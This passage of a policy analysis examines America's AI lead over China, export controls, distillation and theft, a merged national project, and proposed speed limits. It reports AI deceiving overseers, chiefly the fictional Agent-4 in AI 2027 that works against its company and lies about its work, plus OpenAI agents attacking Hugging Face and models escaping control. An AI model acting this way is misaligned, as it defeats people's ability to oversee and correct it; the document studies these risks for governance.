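Even so, the rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that NVIDIA told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. If this reduces Chinese compute, the effect on models should start to appear in 2027.

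### Chips that America agreed to sell

The US government tightened some controls in 2026 and loosened others. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would deny licenses to export H200-class chips to China, and officials now judge each application separately. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the change followed a summit between Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

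The House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on the approvals in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received permission for 272,000 chips, although all four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

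Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales rose in the following months, and then NVIDIA stopped shipping without explaining why.

| Stage | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to export | 3.4 million NVIDIA and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
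| The US government approved | 879,000 chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| NVIDIA sold under licence | $2.4 billion of H200-generation products | Quarter ending 25 October 2026 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Early November 2026 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies received | About 10,000 H200s each | Months before November 2026 |

The sales and storage figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 stored chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's usual price. Buyers may not yet have paid for most of them, or one of the figures may be wrong.

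The chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission to import them in bulk, as it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Part of America's present advantage in compute therefore depends on a Chinese policy that Beijing could reverse at any time.

### Copying and stealing models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said the company was shutting down millions of accounts a week involved in distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

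Chhabra put the national lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation. By those figures, distillation has halved America's lead. But nobody can observe what the lead would have been, and Anthropic has an interest in stopping others from copying its products.

Distillation would also help a Chinese developer while an American one paused, because the Chinese developer could keep copying models already on sale. But distillation can't easily take a developer far past the model it is copying. To go further, the Chinese developer would need to run many more experiments of its own, and a chip shortage would then slow it down more. Controls on compute may therefore matter most once China has nearly caught up.

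In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, apparently worried about cyberattacks, briefly required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. By September it was releasing new models again.

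A ban on foreign users would make distillation harder if companies could enforce it. But Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its ordinary customers by nationality, and people who open fraudulent accounts would be even harder to identify. Congress has considered a narrower approach, and by May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill against distillation.

Theft would be worse than distillation, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the whole model. If China stole one, America's lead would shrink to whatever it had built since, and chip controls would limit only how widely China could use the stolen model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, and broke into a few. The campaign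 shows that capable attackers are active, though not that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

Export law now restricts model weights less than the Biden administration intended. The administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export some weights, but the government never enforced it. The November rule removed that category of controls, according to Morrison Foerster. Licences wouldn't prevent theft, which companies must mostly guard against through their own security. A developer that uses part of its lead to improve security may therefore protect the rest.

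### Could tighter controls give 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that if America and its allies stopped both the evasion of chip controls and distillation, it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With that lead, China would not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030.

The rough calculation from research speeds offers a check on Anthropic's range. If the lead is now three to eight months and every leak stops immediately, a gain of five or six months a year would bring the lead to between 13 and 20 months by the end of 2028. Anthropic's range is therefore possible, but it depends on almost perfect enforcement and on Chinese developers learning little from the methods that American companies publish or the models they release.

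Closing the gaps in chip controls might lengthen the lead less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic cites a study that estimates America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stronger restrictions. Parrack puts the present ratio at about nine. The two estimates may be based on different ways of counting chips, but they suggest that most of any increase in the lead would have to come from stopping distillation or from keeping the ratio high for several years.

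Chinese executives provide some of the best evidence that the compute shortage matters. Anthropic reports that leaders of top Chinese developers worry about falling further behind because they lack compute. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying controlled American chips would be "huge, really huge". Such remarks go against the speakers' interests, because they encourage Washington to keep the controls. But Anthropic chose which remarks to cite, and none includes an estimate of the effect in months.

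The claim has been hard to test so far. In April 2025 Amodei expected well-enforced controls to give a lead of one or two years, and the lead has stayed well below that on most measures. Anthropic blames the leaks, which may be right, but it could give the same explanation whatever the controls achieved. The November rule should allow a better test. If the lead still hasn't grown by 2028, even though the government has enforced the rule and American companies have brought distillation under control, Anthropic's forecast will look much too high.

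### What critics say

One objection is that Chinese developers learn to use compute more efficiently when it is scarce. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to methods that save compute, such as compressing models. Chinese programmers also turned to open models. Around major American policy announcements, the number of copies programmers made of each Chinese-linked language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 a week, compared with 0.012 for American-linked projects.

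These are correlations, and the release of ChatGPT within two months of the October 2022 controls also gave researchers everywhere a reason to change direction. American companies can also use any efficient methods that Chinese developers publish, and they have more chips to use them on. So the effect this objection describes probably reduces the benefit of controls without cancelling it. DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence for the objection than it may seem, because DeepSeek used NVIDIA's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with the American rules of the time.

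A shift towards open models could still be bad for safety. Anthropic notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If controls encourage Chinese developers to release the weights of more of their models, America's lead may grow by some months while dangerous abilities spread more widely.

Critics also argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry, and Jin and colleagues cite research that found such an effect. But Anthropic points out that Beijing started its main industrial programmes years before the controls. In 2026, Beijing also held back American chips that Washington was willing to sell. China apparently wants its own industry whether or not America restricts sales. Controls may speed up that effort, but so far they have left Chinese companies with much less compute than their rivals.

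Export controls only delay China, since the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve, and Chinese factories will eventually produce more chips. This is a further objection to the controls, but delay is what matters for safety, because a Chinese developer that reaches that level a year later still gives America an extra year.

Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales. Jin and colleagues note that when the government began requiring licences for the H20, another NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market, the company wrote off billions of dollars in inventory. The $2.4 billion from a single quarter of licensed sales is another indication of the market's value. But while AI chips are scarce, NVIDIA can probably sell much of its production elsewhere. If American developers buy those chips, controls lengthen the national lead partly by speeding up the race among American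 developers.

### Do the controls make anyone use the time for safety?

The stated purpose of the November rule is to protect national security and foreign policy. The rule refers to weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, which are dangers from how a foreign power might use AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that the government wants to promote the use of American technology around the world. The new duties it describes fall on exporters, chip factories and foreign data centres, and none requires an American AI developer to slow down or do more safety research.

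The bills before Congress would mostly tighten the same kind of control. In January the House voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote access to chips, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Seth reported in July that lawmakers were preparing further limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. In December Nanos and colleagues still expected more legislation.

The safety argument for export controls comes mainly from outside the government, from people such as Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has commercial reasons to make it, because Chinese developers sell cheaper models that compete with its own and need the same scarce chips. NVIDIA, AMD and data centre owners with Chinese tenants have a commercial interest in looser controls. The US government also earns money from licensed sales, through a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States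 on their way to China.

Even Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 doesn't include a slowdown. In it, American companies are still releasing much stronger models, and the national lead is still growing. Anthropic argues that this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but doesn't say how many months should go to safety. Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown four months after the paper came out.

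Without something like that proposal, a longer national lead does little for a company that wants to pause. Suppose controls raise the lead over China from 8 months to 24 while Google remains six weeks behind Anthropic. Anthropic can still pause for only six weeks before Google catches up. Under a common rule, American developers could gain up to 24 months instead of 8.

Export law could be part of such a rule, since the June directive took two of Anthropic's models off the market at short notice. But the directive applied only to Anthropic and controlled who could use its models. Anthropic could still build its next model, and its American rivals could keep selling theirs.

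## Would merging American developers turn the national lead into time for safety?

A single American project could use the whole national lead for safety, because its nearest rival would be Chinese. But a rule covering all American developers would provide the same time without a merger, so the case for a single project depends on whether it would also be faster, more secure or easier to stop. The main drawback of a single project is that a small group of people would control the most powerful AI in the country. In 2026 officials in Washington discussed government ownership of part of the leading companies, which would be a much smaller step than merging them.

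### What one project would gain

Given the gaps of late 2026, merging Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would extend the longest possible pause from a few weeks to between three and eight months. The merger would have to include all three.

One project could also pool the companies' compute, which might lengthen the lead. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed rises with compute to the power of 0.51. A single American project with the country's full ninefold compute advantage would therefore do research 9^0.51, or about 3.1, times as fast as a single Chinese one. It could slow to a third of its full speed and still keep its lead, whereas today's leader could slow only to about half.

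The 3.1 is probably too high, because frontier developers don't control all of America's compute.

### Less racing at home

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define one project as a single organisation doing all the pretraining, whether the government merges the other developers into it or closes them.

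They accept that a merger would reduce racing between American companies, but by less than it might seem, because teams inside one project can still compete. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition, since rival companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible. And the government could slow companies down by regulating them, without merging them.

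A government strong enough to merge Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could presumably also limit how fast they develop AI. Hadshar and Davidson concede that regulation might fail because good rules are hard to write for such a new field. For instance, if companies could hide forbidden training runs from inspectors, each would have reason to suspect the others, and a merger would remove that problem.

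In the forum discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one commenter argued that any regulation strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, since one body would decide who trains which models and when. One of the two researchers who wrote the piece replied that the difference between regulation and centralisation still matters, because under regulation no single project has sole control of the technology.

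The same commenter made a better argument for merging, which applies even if the companies are well regulated. Each project that builds AGI might produce a misaligned system, so having fewer projects reduces the risk. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, three independent projects have a 14 per cent chance of at least one failure. A researcher replied that one careful project can also rescue the rest, by sharing a method of alignment or producing convincing evidence of danger. The researcher thought this would hold for the next few years, but could easily stop being true once AI is powerful enough to design weapons that could end the world.

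### Speed and security

A merger could shorten the lead by slowing American research. Hadshar and Davidson expect one project to have more bureaucracy and perhaps fewer new ideas. In the forum thread, John Wentworth predicted that it would slow progress massively. The thread's main example is nuclear fusion. On one account, many research groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of a single reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century. Another commenter thought it more likely that fusion had centralised because it was hard, and said that today's fusion companies depend on magnets and electronics that nobody had in the 1960s.

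Every month the merged project lost to paperwork would shorten the lead it could use for safety work, because Chinese developers wouldn't slow down with it. This is a drawback even for people who might welcome a slower project because they want more time for safety.

Theft could also wipe out the lead. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could expect more government help. A commenter in the thread supposed that a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a single project's model. With three projects, the spy must divide its effort and has only a 33 per cent chance against each, but its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. This assumes that the three models are about equally worth stealing, which is reasonable for companies within weeks of one another.

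Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would also provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before the merged project's defences were ready. On the commenter's numbers, the advantage of merging disappears if the extra attention raises the spy's chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. The merged project might also employ more people than the companies it replaced, which would give a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit. In an example from the thread, three developers with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000. One of the researchers expected the government to be able to protect two to five projects against foreign states, which would make security a weak reason to merge.

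### Would one project be easier to stop?

If the government merged American developers into a single project, Hadshar and Davidson argue, its most likely reason would be to beat China. A project founded for that purpose might be politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even if the merger had given it a longer lead. They also expect China to respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, and by trying harder to steal American models. China might even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

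Some commenters in the thread thought one project would be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree and its researchers could pause to investigate a warning sign without a domestic rival passing them. One of the two researchers agreed that a single project is potentially a lot easier to stop.

Both sides can be right, because the head of a single project could stop it with one order but might be less willing to give that order than the head of a company, depending on who is in charge. In 2026 a national project would have answered to President Trump, who opposed a slowdown, whereas OpenAI could pause its training without his permission. A merger under an administration that opposes a common rule would therefore give the decision to pause to people who have already rejected a pause.

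### The merger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a merger in detail. It is fiction, but it draws on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The merger happens in November 2027, and the writers say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4, the AI that does most of its research, is working against it. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying about its work, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain then trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English so that people can check what it is planning. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times as fast as it would be with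 humans alone, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December, OpenBrain has used up its two-month lead over DeepCent.

Meanwhile the president has used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies. The companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, and their leaders get a place in the new project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10 per cent. OpenBrain is ahead again by February 2028, when its AI makes research 200 times as fast and DeepCent's makes it 150 times as fast.

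By the smallest-gap rule, this merger frees none of the national lead. AI 2027 places OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind it, further back than DeepCent, which had caught up partly by stealing a model. China already sets the limit, so the merger helps only by adding compute, which lets OpenBrain regain a lead it has already used up. In late 2026, real American rivals are mostly closer to the leader than Chinese developers are, so a merger would free more time than it does in the story.

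The merged project doesn't use its new lead to slow down a second time. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, some people beg for more time, but the project carries on because DeepCent is close behind. Hadshar and Davidson feared this behaviour, and it happens here even though the project has five times its rival's compute.

The story ends well for humanity mainly because OpenBrain solves alignment within a few months. *AI 2027* calls its own technical assumptions optimistic and says that it doesn't recommend the ending as a plan. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the story.

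### The price is concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about who would control a single project. Rival companies have the expertise to notice when a competitor is misbehaving, for example by training its AI to be secretly loyal to a few executives. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, while a single project could keep its best one for itself. And because a single project would work closely with the government, fewer independent centres of power would be left to resist either. At worst, a small group could seize permanent control of the country.

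In *AI 2027*, control passes to a committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. The committee lets every member read all conversations with the AI, to stop members using it to plot. *AI 2027* treats it as plausible that the committee eventually gives up its power, or that it never does.

Limiting a merged project's role might reduce the danger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that may only pretrain models and test their safety, and must share the models with private companies that adapt and sell them. This would let one organisation decide how fast to go while many companies still profit. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses customers.

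They conclude that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good, but guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. Their guess depends partly on how likely they think other disasters are. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, so even a merger that removed this risk would lower the total risk by less than 10 percentage points. If the merger raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by the same amount, and the two outcomes were equally bad, it would have no net benefit. Someone who believes the 75 per cent figure in Gan's race model could accept a much larger risk of dictatorship.

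But even that person should compare a merger with a common rule, which leaves several companies to watch one another. Compared with a rule, a merger would pool compute, reduce the number of separate attempts and make cheating harder. Pooling compute would gain a few months at most in the near future, and bureaucracy could cancel that gain. The harm from a merger could be permanent. A merger therefore makes most sense as a last resort, if the government finds that it can't enforce a rule and the danger from AI looks very high.

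After more conversations about races, one of the two researchers became somewhat more supportive of merging, writing in the thread that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. Two equally advanced projects would still need a common rule, though it should be easier to inspect two companies than six.

### How far have the proposals got?

The ideas that reached the White House in 2026 were about ownership. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out of it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Sam Altman had himself suggested OpenAI give up shares. Later that month, Trump was still exploring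 the idea, which he presented as a way to make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

A government with shares in every leading company would have less reason to care which of them won. But it would also profit from their growth, and a small stake wouldn't let it order any of them to stop. Even this modest plan met opposition from the right, where Adam Thierer argued against both central management and public ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*.

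Other government schemes only sound like a national project. Officials compared the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the Genesis Mission chose 278 research projects in July, most of them led by universities and national laboratories, while technology companies promised compute and money. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its tasks include talking to AI companies, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

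In *AI 2027*, the Defense Production Act makes the merger possible. The actual US government has threatened to use the act for a different purpose. ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models or be compelled to under the act. This suggests that officials would be willing to use the act against an AI company, but not that they would use it to gain time for safety.

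Calls for full public control have come from outside the government. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for it on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. That month, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. One would amount to consolidation by force, because a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

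The AI Futures Project now recommends nearly the opposite of the fictional merger in its *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries, with all of them advancing slowly and each side able to verify the slowdown.

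## Can American developers slow down together without merging?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could use the national lead for safety without merging if the same limit on development speed applied to all three. By December 2026, researchers had published several designs for such a limit, but Congress had not passed one, and the companies' only joint agreement did not cover speed.

Under a common rule, a company can slow down without losing its place. If all three work at half speed, a rival six weeks behind the leader needs twelve weeks to reach the leader's present level. The companies keep their order, but the national lead shrinks because a Chinese developer outside the rule keeps going, though perhaps more slowly than before. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that such a developer would have weaker American models to copy and fewer American methods to steal.

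The rule has to cover research inside the companies as well as releases. If it limited only releases, each company could keep building in private, and the fastest builder would be ahead when the limit ended.

### Amodei's plan

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

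He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can use extra time to study the real problem.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

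1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
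3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Only the second step is a common rule for American companies. The first doesn't slow anyone down, but it lets others check whether a company has kept a promise to slow down.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Under the first three, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and every frontier developer would have to let evaluators work inside the company. The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would pace frontier development more generally. Lifland reports that, rather than cap research compute, Amodei would prefer to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without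 matching improvements in safety.

Amodei also wants the law to be a minimum. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei would let states set stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic proposal, a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. Under the proposal, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that doubled the speed of AI research might not directly threaten that much harm, so this test alone might not slow development.

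Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also prefers pacing to a pause, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. A law would have to define "too fast", and proposals so far do this in three main ways.

### What a speed limit could measure

| Tool | Quantity it limits | Who checks | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
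| Waiting period | How new a model can be when it helps with AI research | Auditors who can see what the company's models are doing | Running the new model on hidden chips; calling capability work safety work |
| Cap on research compute | Share of chip time that goes to capability research | Independent auditors with access to the company's records | Hiding or mislabelling work; buying training data from outside firms |
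| Proof of safety | Danger from a model or from the company's whole operation | Outside risk assessors or a regulator | Persuading or pressuring the assessors to accept a weak argument |

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to new models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

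Auditors would have to decide whether each use of a new model counted as AI research. Ideally companies could still use the model for testing, monitoring and safety research, but they could mislabel other AI research under any of these exceptions. The words "significantly greater capabilities" could create another loophole, because a company might improve its models in many small steps, none large enough to start the restriction period.

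People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object to this tool, because if they are right, the wait will do companies little harm. The tool would also encourage companies to release a model to the public before using it to build the next one, so outsiders would see new abilities earlier.

**Caps on research compute.** *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record all their computing in chip-hours, with details such as who ran each job, on which model and for what purpose. The companies would publish how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would verify the figures. In the proposal's example, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and raises the share for serving customers to 51 per cent, so it can earn more money while it slows down.

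A company could still turn customer service into research by training on its customers' data. It could also pay an outside firm to generate training data on that firm's own chips. The AI Futures Project would ban both and enforce the bans with auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties.

Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of anything they count as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research under that label would pay for all the computing and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

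Dean and Larsen think that determined cheating would defeat their basic method of record-keeping, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Even that might matter, because if the error is 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company under a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent for capability research.

A waiting period needs much the same records. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors who read everything a new model does on known machines would miss a copy running elsewhere.

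**Proof of safety.** *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes the usual form of this proposal, in which a company must argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

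This approach targets the danger directly instead of using speed as a proxy. It rewards a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, and it should slow development most in the late stages, when Bostrom and others expect a month to matter most. The AI Futures Project considers it the best method if governments can make it work.

Its sketch of a possible limit shows how hard that would be. It starts from the example behind Gan's race model, an 18-month takeoff with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The regulator wants to reduce that chance to about 40 per cent, so it allows each of three companies a risk of about 1 per cent a month, which adds up to about 42 per cent over 18 months. But a limit that slows development also lengthens the dangerous period. If the period lasted 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 per cent. To stay near 40 per cent, the regulator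 would have to cut the monthly limit to just under 0.6 per cent, and nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI company that precisely.

Westover makes a related objection. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and they might approve dangerous projects. Westover also compares waiting for a failed safety test to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. OpenAI's second pause gives this worry some support, because the repairs made during the first pause had left a gap.

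Limits that depend on judgement are also easier for a government to abuse. Officials could fail a company they disliked and pass its rivals, whereas a cap is the same percentage for everyone. This concern is not just theoretical, since the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026.

For now, a cap or a waiting period looks more practical. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as equal to waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, so they would ideally use both. They think the two are close enough that if one is much more feasible politically, campaigners should push for that one.

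### Why the delays are small

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several of these measures would gain. Its figures are medians of wide ranges, from a model of how AI automates AI research.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
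| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland made the first five estimates. The longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. The 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

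A waiting period gains so little time because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20 per cent faster. In a 75-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 62.5 days with the new one, so they lose 12.5 days. After five new models, the total loss is about two months. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, they would lose more than five weeks in a single wait. That helps to explain why the estimated delay is longer for the later milestone.

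Postponing a pretraining run sets a company back even less, because the company keeps improving its methods in the meantime and recovers most of the lost progress once the run starts.

A cap has a larger effect because it takes chips away from research every day. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 15 per cent would leave it with less than a quarter of its earlier compute, but by Parrack's estimate of how speed rises with compute, it would still run at nearly half its earlier speed.

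Gan's race model gives a shorter delay for a cap of this size, between four and ten months. Its takeoff is also shorter, so the delay has less time to build up. The estimates aren't fully independent, since Gan used the AI Futures Project's example, but in both a cap would gain months, and perhaps a year.

The two-month delay from Amodei's waiting period would fit within the national lead on most measures. A year's delay would be longer than the three-to-eight-month lead of late 2026, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.

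### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

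The Accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Each company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
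- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Their agreement acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense but creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. At the launch, the vice president also said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

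None of these commitments limits speed. A company could set up all four layers and still devote two-thirds of its compute to capability research. If its monitoring found a serious fault, the company might have to stop to repair it, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, but could then return to full speed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the Accord, so a speed limit with the same members would cover the three American developers that set the pace. The Accord's outside auditors could check such a limit if companies gave them the necessary access. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

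### Is it legal to agree on a speed limit?

The companies may not be free to add a speed limit to the Accord themselves. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, because customers end up with less choice or worse quality. An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to improve their models more slowly could fall under those restrictions, whatever the companies' reasons.

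An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages safety cooperation, whether or not a court would object. It calls a coordinated pause the most acute form of this problem and cites a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably do the same.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reported that he had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

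Both have a point, because they address different kinds of cooperation. Companies can secure their own systems, publish safety methods and admit auditors without promising one another anything about speed. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission for its pauses. But a company that will slow down only if its rivals do has to reach some understanding with them, which is legally risky.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The companies can point out that Anthropic carried on in August while OpenAI paused, which is not how partners in a secret slowdown would behave. But even a weak lawsuit can lead company lawyers to warn executives against discussing the pace of development with competitors.

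In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies that they may share test results and safety methods. It would do less to protect an agreement to slow down, because customers can sue whatever the regulators advise.

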